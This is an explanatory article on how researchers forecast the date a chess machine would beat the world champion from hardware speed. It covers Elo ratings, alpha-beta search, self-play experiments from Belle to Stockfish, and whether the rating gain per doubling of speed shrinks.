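# Forecasting chess machines from hardware speed: how the method worked and how well it did

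## The forecasting question and the chess terms it needs

From the late 1970s, computer-chess researchers tried to predict by extrapolation the year in which a machine would overtake the best human chess player. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec later made similar forecasts. The forecasters plotted the strength of chess programs against the speed of their computers (or against how far ahead the programs searched, or the year), extended the line, and read off a date.

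The question was in what year a machine would beat the world chess champion in a match at tournament speed. This happened on 11 May 1997, when the world champion, Garry Kasparov, resigned the last game of a six-game match against IBM's chess supercomputer Deep Blue and lost the match 3.5 to 2.5.

The date is later if the machine must win a match, and later still if it must play at tournament speed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, described his team's task as winning a match with at least three minutes for each move. Fast games are much easier for a machine. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in blitz, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. The first win in a regulation game came 11 years later. A match is harder than a single game because the human learns. In 1984 David Levy, an International Master who knew the typical weaknesses of computers,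 won all four games against Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength. Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games of their 1996 match, then lost the last two.

### Elo ratings

A forecast of this kind needs playing strength as a number. Chess has one in the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, who designed the system for the US Chess Federation before the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it. Ratings are set so that the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

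expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. If D is 0, the expected score is one half. If D is 200, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over ten games, the stronger player should score between seven and eight points. The conversion table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) also lists 0.76 for gaps of 198 to 206 points.

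Predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change none of them. This is why FIDE can call its own scale "an arbitrary one". The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate a rating difference from a score. A player who scores a share p of the points against an opponent is 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points stronger, so a 75% score implies a gap of about 190. Chess programmers used this calculation whenever they wanted a rating difference from a set of games.

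Ratings change with results, typically by a rule like the one in the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae*: new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast the rating moves. Expected scores fit real games decently, though not exactly. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, an analysis of a large body of games, found that favourites over much of the range score somewhat less than their ratings imply. In the 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, the stronger players scored 88.2% against an expected 91%.

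Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists familiar landmarks on the upper part of the scale. Players call anyone rated 2200 or higher a "master". FIDE requires 2400 for the International Master title and 2500 for grandmaster. Kasparov was the first to pass 2800 and peaked at 2851, while Bobby Fischer peaked at 2785. An average tournament player is rated around 1500. The champion of the 1980s and 1990s was therefore rated near 2800, and by the formula such a player should score about 85% against a new grandmaster at 2500 and 97% against a master at 2200.

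National rating lists diverge from FIDE's over time, and American ratings ran higher in those years. A machine's American rating was therefore not quite on the same scale as a champion's FIDE rating, but forecasts sometimes mixed the two.

### How a brute-force program finds its move

Some early programmers wanted chess machines to recognise patterns and form plans as people do. Others favoured brute-force search, which examines every line of play to a given depth, except those proved irrelevant, instead of using chess knowledge to select moves. Forecasts from hardware speed concern brute-force programs because extra computing power improves their play most directly.

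The basic design goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon around 1950. The program generates every legal move from the current position, then every reply, then every answer to each reply. One move by one side is called a ply. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, credits the computer scientist Arthur Samuel with introducing the term in 1959. The program can't search to the end of the game, so it stops at a chosen depth, counted in plies, and scores each position it has reached with an evaluation function. This formula mostly adds up the pieces, with smaller terms for things like pawn structure and king safety.

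The program then passes the scores back up the tree using the minimax rule. A position where the program is to move gets the best score among its successors, and one where the opponent is to move gets the worst, since the opponent is assumed to choose the most damaging reply.

Suppose a program searches two plies to choose between two moves, A and B, scoring positions in pawns from its own side. The opponent's two replies lead to +3 and −1 after A, and to +1 and 0 after B. The opponent would choose the lower score each time, so A is worth −1 and B is worth 0. The program plays B, even though the highest score in the tree, +3, comes after A.

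At the bottom of the tree, most programs use quiescence search, which follows captures (and sometimes checks) until the position is quiet. Without it, the search could stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces, when the count of material is misleading. Hsu cites an early measurement in which quiescence search was worth as much as four extra plies, for only two to four times the work. Programs may also search forcing lines much further than other lines. In 1997 Deep Blue searched about 12 plies in general and up to about 40 along forcing lines. "Search depth" in the forecasts normally means the general figure.

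The obstacle is the size of the tree. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a search of D plies ends in roughly 35^D positions. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this number by dropping a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than a move already examined. This doesn't change the move the program plays. In the example above, if the program has already found that B is worth 0, it can drop A when the first reply it examines leads to −1. A is then worth at most −1, so the program doesn't need to examine the opponent's other reply.

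How much this saves depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. Had it examined the reply worth +3 first, it would have needed the other one as well. With the worst possible ordering, alpha-beta saves nothing. With the best possible ordering, the number of end positions falls to W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1, where W is the number of moves per position and the brackets round D/2 up and down; Marsland credits the proof to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. For an even depth that is about twice the square root of the full tree. With W = 35 the numbers are:

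| Depth in plies | End positions, full tree | End positions, best case of alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 5 | 53 million | 44,099 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 7 | 64 billion | 1.5 million |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

These savings determined how deep a real machine could search. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle, a special-purpose chess computer, at Bell Laboratories. By 1980 it examined 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, or about 29 million in three minutes. According to the table, a full search could not have completed its fifth ply in that time, while a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search would have completed eight. Practical programs did not order moves perfectly and spent much of their time on quiescence search, but good ones came fairly close to the best case.

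The last column grows unevenly, by a factor of 18 for one ply and about 2 for the next. The effective branching factor is the average factor by which the work grows with each extra ply. Here it is the square root of 35, or 5.9, because the work grows 35-fold over two plies. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) puts it at six with alpha-beta and 38 without. In Hsu's later account of Deep Blue, four extra plies multiply the number of positions by about a thousand, which is a factor of about 5.6 per ply. Five or six is therefore a fair figure for programs of the early 1980s. The factor depends on the program as well as the game, and Regan notes that later pruning methods, which are riskier than alpha-beta, can bring it under 2.

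Tournament rules roughly fixed the time per move, at about three minutes. Programs of this period searched one ply deep, then two, then three, until that time ran out, so a faster computer searched deeper. This means that search depth can be converted into hardware speed. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, searching one ply deeper takes a computer six times as fast, or about 2.6 doublings in speed. If the factor is five, it takes about 2.3 doublings.

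### Four inputs and one date

The forecasters could now join the two halves, rating and speed. Their method takes four inputs.

- The present rating of the best machine.
- The target rating, meaning the rating taken to stand for world-champion strength.
- Points per doubling: the rating gained when a program searches twice as many positions per move.
- Doublings per year: how often the available computing speed doubles.

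The output is a date. The gap is the target rating minus the present rating, and the yearly gain is points per doubling times doublings per year. Dividing the gap by the yearly gain gives the number of years to wait.

Some forecasters worked with points per ply and converted using the effective branching factor. Others drew a graph. If every doubling of computing power adds the same number of points, rating plotted against computing power on a logarithmic axis is a straight line. Such a plot is called a technology curve, and the forecast date is where the line reaches the champion's level. Plots against depth work the same way, because each ply takes about the same number of doublings. One of Hsu's slides in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* plots FIDE rating against search depth. It shows Belle at four to eight plies, three later machines (Hitech,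 Deep Thought and a Deep Blue prototype), a target zone for Deep Blue, and Kasparov's level.

The forecaster has to choose what rating the machine must reach. A machine with the same rating as the champion has an expected score of 50%, or three points out of six, so using the champion's rating as the target predicts when the match becomes even. Predicting when the machine will probably win requires a higher target, which gives a later year. A machine rated 100 points above the champion, for example, has an expected score of 64%, or 3.8 points out of six.

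The 1990 article by Hsu and colleagues, who built the machine Deep Thought and then began its successor at IBM, contains every part of such a forecast. They started from Deep Thought's rating of 2552 on the American list, took Kasparov's record as the mark to pass, and based the expected gain on "the observed relation between processing speed and playing strength". Instead of a yearly rate of doubling, they used the design of one new machine, which would be at least 1,000 times as fast. They gave the date as "perhaps as soon as 1992", though they were also counting on improvements other than speed.

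This scheme has no separate input for better chess knowledge. Speed was the quantity engineers could plan for. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Thought's builders, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that using technology to gain speed was "an easy way to make progress"; adding knowledge was harder, and there was no unit for measuring it.

All this works only if the machine's rating and the champion's mean the same thing. Chess was unusually well suited to this because a program can play a rated player under the ordinary rules, with a human moving its pieces, and the result goes into the same formula as any other. Shannon had pointed out in 1950 that playing a machine against a human would give a clear measure of its ability. By 1990 Deep Thought had played dozens of games under the auspices of the US Chess Federation, including 10 against grandmasters under tournament conditions, in which it scored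 half the points.

Such games were scarce, however. Regan counts only a few hundred notable ones between people and computers at standard speed over 40 years, and at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. If a machine had an even score over twelve games, turning one loss into a win would raise its implied rating by nearly 60 points. Games between computers did not help, since they had no connection to the human rating pool.

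In the late 1970s, Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec looked for a way round the shortage. They gave the same 24 test positions to programs and to human players from different rating classes. The humans solved between 2 and 21 of them, and their scores rose with rating, so a program's score could be converted into a rating. This gave Belle a rating of 2150 and a rival, Chess 4.9, a rating of 2050. These samples were also small, but programmers could get as many games as they liked by playing a program against a copy of itself with less time or a shallower search. They then used Elo's formula to convert the score into rating points.

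## Measuring how many rating points deeper search is worth

Points per doubling, the number of rating points a program gains on a computer twice as fast, was the hardest of the four inputs to obtain. Rating lists supplied the present rating and the target, and engineers knew roughly how fast their hardware was improving, but points per doubling had to be measured. Some researchers compared the tournament results of different programs with their speeds. Others played a program against a copy of itself that searched less deeply.

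### Comparing programs of different speeds

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) traces the first attempts to 1978, when James Gillogly and Monty Newborn independently related the strength of chess programs to computing power.

Gillogly's Tech was a deliberately simple brute-force program that counted only material at the end of each line. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Tech*, the program used positional knowledge only to choose between moves that came out equal in material. In *The Technology Chess Program* (1988), a reprint of a paper from the early 1970s, Gillogly offered Tech as a benchmark that would improve as computers did, so that other programmers could see whether their chess knowledge gained them anything over computing power alone. Rushton and Marsland (1973) gave Tech's American rating as about 1300, the level of a weak amateur with little tournament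 experience.

Gillogly's 1978 doctoral thesis introduced the technology curve. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a version that measures computing power as the base-2 logarithm of positions per second, so its slope is the number of rating points per doubling of speed.

Newborn, a computer scientist, plotted the number of positions each of several programs searched in three minutes (the average time for a tournament move) against the strength the program had shown in tournaments. His rule was that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 rating points.

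The programs he had observed searched between four and six plies. At a branching factor of 5.5, two plies correspond to a 30-fold difference in speed, which is worth about 500 points under the rule. A forecaster had to extend the line much further than that, because Chess 4.9, one of the best programs of the period, rated about 2050 on Bratko and Kopec's test, some 700 points short of a world champion.

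The advantage of such a plot is that the ratings come from real tournament games at tournament speed. Its weakness is that the programs also differ in their evaluation functions, quiescence searches and opening books, and a team with access to a very fast computer may well have also had more time and skill to put into the program. Suppose one program examines 1,000 positions per second and has a rating of 1500, while another examines 16,000 and has a rating of 1900. The speeds are four doublings apart, so the slope is 100 points per doubling. But if 120 of the 400 points come from the second program's better evaluation function, speed is worth only 70 points per doubling.

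In *Computer chess tactics and strategy*, Szabo (1984) used the technology curve to measure how effective a program's chess knowledge was, and by that measure judged Nuchess the best program of the day. This makes sense only if programs of equal speed can differ a good deal in strength. If they can, a line drawn through a handful of programs depends heavily on which ones happened to have fast computers.

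If programs keep improving as computers get faster, a slope that includes both effects may predict the date better than the effect of speed alone. But such a slope includes more than the value of speed, and adding a separate allowance for better software would count some of the improvement twice.

Plots that combine results from different years have another problem, because the rating scale can change. In a newsgroup post, *Re: chess ratings, etc.*, Wright (1982) noted that the US Chess Federation had recently raised its ratings to reverse a long decline. American ratings from before and after about 1980 were therefore not strictly comparable.

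Changing the speed of a single program and measuring its rating against people would avoid most of these difficulties. Gillogly came close to this with Tech. In another newsgroup post, *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs* (Gillogly 1981), he recalled that each extra half-hour for 50 moves, starting from two hours, had been worth another 80 points on the American scale. Going from 120 to 180 minutes would thus gain 160 points for 50% more time, or 0.58 doublings. This is about 270 points per doubling, nearly three times Newborn's figure. Gillogly did not mention how many games the estimate was based on. Tech was also in class D, the American band from 1200 to 1399, and he expected the gain to level off a few classes higher.

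### Playing a program against itself

Ken Thompson kept the program the same and changed only the search depth. His machine, Belle, suited this experiment because its special-purpose hardware could get through games at considerable depth. IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master* gives its search depth as eight plies in 1978, when Belle won its first North American computer championship.

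In a self-play match, two copies of Belle with the same evaluation function played a series of games, one searching a ply deeper than the other. Any lasting difference in the results had to come from the extra ply.

Thompson's first experiment, published in 1982, covered search depths from three to eight plies. Each depth played 20 games against the next, making five matches and 100 games. The four-ply Belle beat the three-ply Belle by 16 to 4, a difference of 241 rating points, and the five-ply Belle beat the four-ply Belle by 14.5 to 5.5, a difference of 168. The average gain over all five matches was 246 points per ply, so the three deeper matches must have been more one-sided on average.

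He and Joe Condon reported a larger experiment in 1983. Six versions of Belle, searching four to nine plies, played a 300-game round robin, with 20 games between each pair. Each version's rating was based on 100 games against five opponents, compared with at most 40 games against its two neighbours in the first experiment. Each additional ply added an average of 217 rating points.

Newborn's rule was in rating points per doubling of speed, while Thompson's results were in points per ply. At a branching factor of 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes log2(5.5), or 2.46, doublings. Newborn's 100 points per doubling therefore equal 246 points per ply, the same as Thompson's first average. The 1983 average of 217 points per ply equals 88 points per doubling.

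The match to the last digit is luck, since it depends on the assumed branching factor. Thompson's 246 points per ply would be 106 points per doubling with a factor of 5 and 95 with a factor of 6. Still, two quite different methods had given nearly the same answer. Condon and Thompson compared their results with Newborn's rule and found that it held from four to six plies, the range Newborn had observed, but that their ratings grew more slowly beyond six plies.

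### Later experiments

Other programmers repeated the exercise over the next 15 years. Most varied depth, as Thompson had. Two experiments varied time or speed instead, which gives rating points per doubling without assuming a branching factor. Szabo and Szabo (1988) connected two Atari ST home computers and played copies of their program TechMate against each other at different time limits. They concluded that the advantage of better technology shrinks as machines improve. Peter Mysliwietz varied the number of processors available to his parallel program, Zugzwang, so that each version was about twice as fast as the one before.

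The table gives the figures in Heinz's memo. The last column converts gains per ply at 2.46 doublings per ply.

| Year | Program | Experimenters | What varied | Games in all | Games per match | Average gain | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | TechMate | Szabo and Szabo | Time | 6,882 | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling | 156 |
| 1990 | Hitech | Berliner and colleagues | Depth, 4–9 plies | 1,056, shared with Lotech | 16 | 195 per ply | 79 |
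| 1990 | Lotech | Berliner and colleagues | Depth, 4–9 plies | 1,056, shared with Hitech | 16 | 232 per ply | 94 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | Mysliwietz | Speed | 450 | 50 | 109 per doubling | 109 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | Schaeffer | Depth, 3–9 plies | 120 | 20 | 228 per ply | 93 |
| 1997 | The Turk | Junghanns and colleagues | Depth, 3–9 plies | 480 | 80 | about 200 per ply | 81 |

Every program except TechMate gained between about 80 and 110 points per doubling. Because the programs ran on very different hardware, this is decent support for a figure near Newborn's. The support is weakened by the four figures converted from gains per ply, which all assume a branching factor of 5.5 even though the true factor differs between programs.

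"Depth" did not mean quite the same thing in each case either. Heinz points out that a fixed-depth search can be uniform, with every line ending at the same ply. In practice the term usually means only that the main search stops at a set depth, while the program follows some lines further and cuts others short. One more ply can therefore add different amounts of search in different programs.

The experiment with Hitech and Lotech also shows how much chess knowledge can distort a comparison between programs. Hans Berliner's team made Lotech by removing knowledge from Hitech. Lotech still evaluated material, the centrality of its pieces and pawn structure, but no longer considered factors such as king safety. The team ran each program at six search depths and played all twelve versions against one another. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt copied out the results in the newsgroup thread *Suggested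 chess experiment* (Arsenault, 1999). When the two programs searched to the same depth, Hitech won every match, by scores between 12–4 and 13.5–2.5. That is a difference of 190 to 290 rating points, about as much as an extra ply is worth. Newborn's plot covered only some 500 points, so differences in knowledge of this size could have changed the slope of his line considerably.

Hyatt concluded that each program has its own curve of rating against speed, and that changing the program changes the curve. He said this in an earlier newsgroup thread started by Jouni Uski, and Andreas Junghanns, who ran the experiment with The Turk, agreed there. A forecaster had to take the slope for a future machine from an existing program, even though the future machine would probably have a different evaluation function and search.

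### How precise the matches were

A match of 20 games is a small sample. Take the one that the five-ply Belle won by 14.5 to 5.5. Its score was 72.5%, or 0.725, which corresponds to a rating difference of 168 points. Heinz calculates the standard error of a score w over n games as

s = √(w(1 − w)/n)

For w = 0.725 and n = 20, the standard error is 0.100. The 95% confidence interval for the true expected score extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 0.53 to 0.92. In rating points, that is about +20 to +426.

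Across this interval, the fifth ply's value ranges from almost nothing to more than two ordinary plies. Dividing the interval by 2.46 gives 8 to 173 points per doubling. The formula treats two draws as a win and a loss, which overstates how much the score varies, so the real interval is a little narrower, but still far too wide for a forecast.

Averaging the matches in an experiment gives a more precise estimate than a single match because some of the errors cancel. Each of Thompson's first five matches had a standard error of 90 to 100 rating points, so their average has a standard error of a little over 40. The figure of 246 points per ply is therefore accurate to within about 85 points, which gives a range of roughly 65 to 135 points per doubling of speed. Thompson's first experiment was enough to show that deeper search added many rating points, but a forecaster using the bottom of the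 range would predict a wait for a champion twice as long as one using the top.

Comparing the gain from one ply with the gain from the next is harder, because each estimate then rests on a single match. In the five matches between neighbouring versions of Hitech, the deeper version scored between 12 and 13.5 points out of 16. A score of 12 implies a gain of 191 rating points and a score of 13.5 implies 293, so a difference of a game and a half changes the estimate by about 100 rating points.

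Heinz re-analysed all the experiments published before his own and concluded that none of them measured differences in playing strength with any confidence. He judged that finding out whether the gain shrinks with depth would take at least 1,000 games per match, far more than any match between neighbouring depths in those experiments had included. A score of 72.5% would give an interval of +145 to +193 rating points over 1,000 games, compared with +20 to +426 over 20 games.

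Researchers did not always realise how many games they needed. In the 1999 thread, Henri Arsenault, a newcomer to the subject, proposed a self-play experiment and guessed that 16 games per match would give 95% confidence. Heinz replied that it took about 500 games to measure a difference of 70 points and 1,000 to measure one of 40 or 50. Mysliwietz had already criticised the small samples in 1994. Junghanns called all the published self-play data "extremely noisy" and would not draw any conclusions from the Hitech and Lotech matches, partly because they had only 16 games each.

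In the longer text that he posted to Arsenault's thread, Heinz does accept that most of the Zugzwang matches, and those of The Turk, show with 95% confidence which version was stronger. But they leave the size of the gain uncertain. For Zugzwang, he put the true gain per step at between 76 and 143 points. That interval includes Newborn's 100 points, but also values that would bring a forecast forward or push it back by a third.

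Playing more games took a lot of computer time at the depths that mattered. A version searching one ply deeper takes five or six times as long over each move, so a match at nine plies takes about 30 times as long as one at seven. Heinz could play thousands of games per match only because he had several fast PCs to himself for months, starting in December 1999, after Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov.

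### Self-play gains and human opponents

A forecast of when a machine will beat the world champion depends on the rating gain from deeper search against people. Self-play may overstate that gain, and playing more games would not have fixed this.

Two copies of a program have the same evaluation function, so they misjudge positions in the same way. If one copy searches a ply deeper, it sees nearly everything the other sees and is well placed to exploit what the other overlooks just beyond its depth. Human players make different mistakes, some of which the program would already have punished at the lesser depth. They can also aim for positions that the program misjudges at any depth it can reach, as Levy did against Cray Blitz, and an extra ply helps the program little in those positions.

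The Hitech and Lotech results allow a rough check on whether self-play exaggerates the value of deeper search, because they show the same increase in depth against two kinds of opponent. In matches between neighbouring versions, Hitech gained an average of 225 points per ply from four plies to seven. Over the same range, its score against Lotech at seven plies rose from 3.5 to 13 out of 16, a gain of only about 160 points per ply, which is consistent with self-play exaggerating the gain. But against Lotech at six plies it gained 230 points per ply, slightly more than in self-play. Matches of 16 games are too short to settle the question, and Lotech was in any case closely related to Hitech and a poor substitute for a human player.

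This possible bias also makes the agreement between Newborn's and Thompson's figures less convincing. Newborn's figure would be too high as a measure of speed alone if the faster computers tended to run the better programs, and Thompson's would be too high if copies of a program are unusually good at exploiting each other's oversights. Two results near 100 points per doubling therefore don't rule out a true value of, say, 70 against people. If it were 70, the wait for the champion's defeat would be over 40% longer than a forecast based on 100 predicted.

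Gillogly's estimate for Tech is the main counterevidence, because it used the human rating scale and was much higher. But it applies to play at around 1300, where many games are decided by simple tactical oversights that a slightly longer search can catch. Neither his figure nor the self-play results measured what a doubling was worth against masters and grandmasters.

### Counting changed moves

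In 1985 Newborn tried a method that didn't require playing any games. A deeper search can improve a program's play only if it sometimes changes the program's choice of move. Newborn therefore counted how often the choice changed, assuming that the new move was generally better than the one it replaced.

Newborn had Belle search 447 positions from real games to 11 plies and tracked how its choice of move changed as the depth increased. If the choice changes less often at greater depths, each new ply should add less strength. According to Heinz, the results corresponded closely to those of Thompson's self-play matches.

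The method needs fewer searches than playing matches does. Games in Heinz's later experiment lasted about 65 moves, and at that length one side in a 20-game match must run 1,300 searches. Newborn needed 447, and each gave a result for every depth along the way. This helped him go two plies deeper than the Belle matches had.

But the count doesn't measure how much each change matters. Replacing one sound move with another counts the same as finding the only move that avoids checkmate, so the same rate of change could correspond to quite different gains in strength at different depths. Some changes may even be for the worse, because a deeper search still relies on the same imperfect evaluation function. To turn the count into rating points, Newborn had to compare it with the results of actual games, which for Belle were Thompson's 20-game matches.

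## Checking whether the gain shrinks as machines get stronger

A technology curve can't stay straight forever. Every chess position has a best possible result, and a program that already achieves it gains nothing by searching further. Draws hold ratings down even before that point. Regan calculates in *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) that if a human rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against a machine and loses the rest, the machine scores 99% and its rating can't exceed 3600. To reach 4000 against such players, it could allow only one draw in 500 games.

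For someone forecasting the defeat of a champion rated 2800, a decline in the gain per doubling of speed would have mattered a great deal if it began at 2300, but not if it began at 3500. Suppose a machine is 700 points short of the target and gains 100 points from the next doubling. If the gain stays at 100, the machine needs seven doublings. If each doubling adds 10% less than the one before, it needs 11.4. If each adds 15% less, all future doublings together add at most 100/0.15, or 667 points, so the machine can't reach the target through speed alone.

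### Early hints of flattening

The first sign that the gain was shrinking came in the 1983 experiment, where Belle's ratings fell behind Newborn's rule beyond six plies. If the first two extra plies matched the rule, Belle's overall average implies that each of the last three added only about 200 points, or 80 points per doubling of speed. In his 1997 book *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Newborn wrote that the gain shrank above a rating of about 2000. Condon and Thompson left any major conclusions to their readers.

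Heinz sees only a slight hint of diminishing returns in these ratings and does not consider it statistically significant. Each rating came from 100 games, so it has a standard error of about 35 points. The change in gain from one ply to the next depends on three such ratings, which makes its standard error roughly 85 points.

Szabo and Szabo were more certain in 1988 that the gain was falling rapidly. They based this on a technology curve fitted to their TechMate games and the Belle results. Their figure of 156 points per doubling is therefore an average over a falling gain.

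Heinz objects that they played too few games at long thinking times, where the flattening should appear. If the faster side's true advantage were 156 points, the 95% interval would typically run from about +136 to +177 for their longest match (1,367 games) and from about +37 to +327 for their shortest (32 games).

Experiments in the 1990s did not settle whether the gain shrinks. Hitech and Lotech showed possible signs of a smaller gain from six plies on, but no clear trend after that. Zugzwang's gain did not visibly decline over nine successive doublings of speed. Versions of The Turk scored slightly better against their shallower neighbours as depth increased beyond six plies. Junghanns and his colleagues still believed that the gain was shrinking. They argued that self-play concealed the decline because chess programs made so many errors and played such long games against themselves. Heinz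 did not think their evidence would hold up under rigorous testing.

Counting how often deeper search changed the chosen move gave no sign of shrinking gains either. In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From nine plies on, each extra ply changed the move in about 15% to 17% of positions, with hardly any decline. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% in his own program, DarkThought, at depths up to 16 plies. Deeper search could still have been adding less strength if the changes at greater depths improved play less.

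### Heinz's experiment with Fritz 6

Heinz's own experiment, published in 2000, was the first with enough games to test whether the gain from an extra ply shrinks as search gets deeper. He used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time, and played seven matches in which one copy searched a ply deeper than the other. The matches had between 1,050 and 3,000 games each, 14,650 in total. He also had two identical eight-ply copies play another 2,500 games to check that the opening book was fair. White scored 51.4%, close enough to even for his purpose.

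| Depths in plies | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

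The twelfth ply was worth half as much as the seventh. The 95% intervals for the sixth and seventh plies lie entirely above those for the ninth to twelfth, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The side that searched deeper lost about 11% of the games at every depth, but it won less often and drew more as depth increased.

Even these matches did not show exactly how the gain declines. Heinz could not rule out that it stayed constant up to eight plies and then dropped to a lower constant level, though he thought this highly unlikely. He also wanted other programs tested, in case the result was specific to Fritz.

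### Measurements on modern programs

Later testers mostly doubled the thinking time or the number of positions searched. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish wiki, has some of the most recent figures. Stockfish is a free chess program and one of the strongest in the world. Its developers gave version 17 a fixed thinking time and played it against version 14, which got one, four, six or eight times as long. Each match had 71,680 games.

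In games of one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, from balanced openings, version 14 was 72 points weaker at equal time, 19 points weaker with four times as long and 7 points weaker with eight times as long. The first two doublings averaged about 26 points each, and the third was worth 12. Blass recalled in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (March 2026) that a doubling used to gain about 70 points, and said that it now gains the top programs almost nothing. For balanced openings, the claim about today's programs is only a modest exaggeration.

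Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, found a similar decline in a different kind of program. His program uses a neural network to guide its search, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did, and he rated it in matches against Stockfish 13 instead of copies of itself. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches per move raised its rating from 2456 to 2925, or 141 points per doubling. The next tenfold increase added 57 points per doubling, and the one after that added 41. Each match had only 100 games, but the drop from 141 to 57 is too large to be chance. At the two largest search budgets, the program ran several searches in parallel, which can weaken play somewhat.

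Both results concern programs at or near superhuman strength. A 2013 series of matches between copies of Houdini 3, a commercial program, starts at a much lower strength. Kai Laskos ran the series, according to the *'AI chess' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern Branwen's website. In each match, one copy searched twice as many positions per move as the other. The ratings below are calculated downward from an assumed 3200 for the largest search.

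| Positions per move before doubling | Approximate rating | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1280 | 303 |
| 4,000 | 1583 | 280 |
| 8,000 | 1863 | 237 |
| 16,000 | 2100 | 208 |
| 32,000 | 2308 | 179 |
| 64,000 | 2487 | 156 |
| 128,000 | 2643 | 136 |
| 256,000 | 2779 | 134 |
| 512,000 | 2913 | 115 |
| 1 million | 3028 | 93 |
| 2 million | 3121 | 79 |

The gain fell at every step, including those below a champion's level. It was still 134 points at a rating of about 2780.

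hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeated the exercise with Stockfish 8. The gain dropped below 70 points at around a million positions per move, whereas Houdini's stayed above 70 up to about four million. Doubling the time from 45 to 90 seconds was worth only 14 points. That match had just 100 games, too few to measure so small a difference, though hippke played 1,000 per match at the slower speeds. The position of the bend evidently depends on the program as well as on the amount of search.

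fastgm, in *Doubling of time control*, a forum thread from 2016, gave a commercial program, Komodo 9.3, eight successive doublings of time, with 3,000 games per match. They were worth 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. The average search depth meanwhile rose from 15 plies to 30, by between 1.6 and 2 plies per doubling and without any slowdown. Komodo thus kept getting deeper at the same rate while each extra ply added less.

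All these programs were getting stronger as they searched more, so the decline could come from the amount of search or from the strength of play. Comparing programs of different strength at the same thinking times helps to separate these two causes. *time odds matches* (2021) gives results for 11 programs as their thinking time doubled four times, from one second per move to 16. Fruit 2.1, rated about 2700 on a list of computer programs, gained 121, 114, 124 and 112 points. ProDeo 3.1, at about 2800, gained 127, 92, 112 and 88. Stockfish 14, at about 3700, gained 38, 35, 15 and 24, and drew between 83% and 89% of its games. The figures vary too much for any single one to be reliable, but the weaker programs clearly gained far more from the same extra time.

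### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Some chess programmers suspect that the flattening comes largely from the rating formula. Two strong players draw most of their games, which pulls the score towards 50%, so the formula gives a small rating difference even if one side almost never loses. H. G. Muller made this point in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. Adam Hair replied with data from the program Gaviota. As its search grew from 2,000 to 128,000 positions per move, its gain per doubling fell from 194 points to 124. When he counted only wins and losses, the gain fell from 265 to 245.

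The same calculation for Heinz's matches with Fritz gives a gain of 250 points for the sixth ply and 191 for the twelfth, a drop of 24%, compared with 47% when draws are included. Draws therefore account for about half of the decline in Fritz and most of it in Gaviota.

Muller also suggested starting games from positions that are nearly won or lost, where slightly better play should affect the result. The Stockfish developers' matches come close to this test because they used unbalanced openings as well as balanced ones. *Useful data* also gives the results on a second scale, which the developers call normalized game pair Elo. The programs play each opening twice with colours reversed, and the scale compares pairs won with pairs lost, ignoring tied pairs. A difference of 100 points means ten times as many pairs won as lost, with a 2–0 result counting double. These points are not equivalent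 to ordinary rating points, but a fall on one scale can be compared with a fall on the other. The table gives Stockfish 14's gain per doubling.

| Base time per game | Openings | Ordinary Elo, up to 4× time | Ordinary Elo, 4× to 8× | Game pair Elo, up to 4× time | Game pair Elo, 4× to 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | 62 | 59 | 72 | 57 |
| 10 seconds | Balanced | 49 | 26 | 66 | 61 |
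| 1 minute | Unbalanced | 38 | 42 | 61 | 48 |
| 1 minute | Balanced | 26 | 12 | 52 | 53 |

With balanced openings, going from ten-second to one-minute games cut the gain from the first two doublings by 46% in ordinary Elo and by 21% in game pair Elo. This is close to the Fritz result. Draws account for much of the apparent decline, but a real decline remains after allowing for them.

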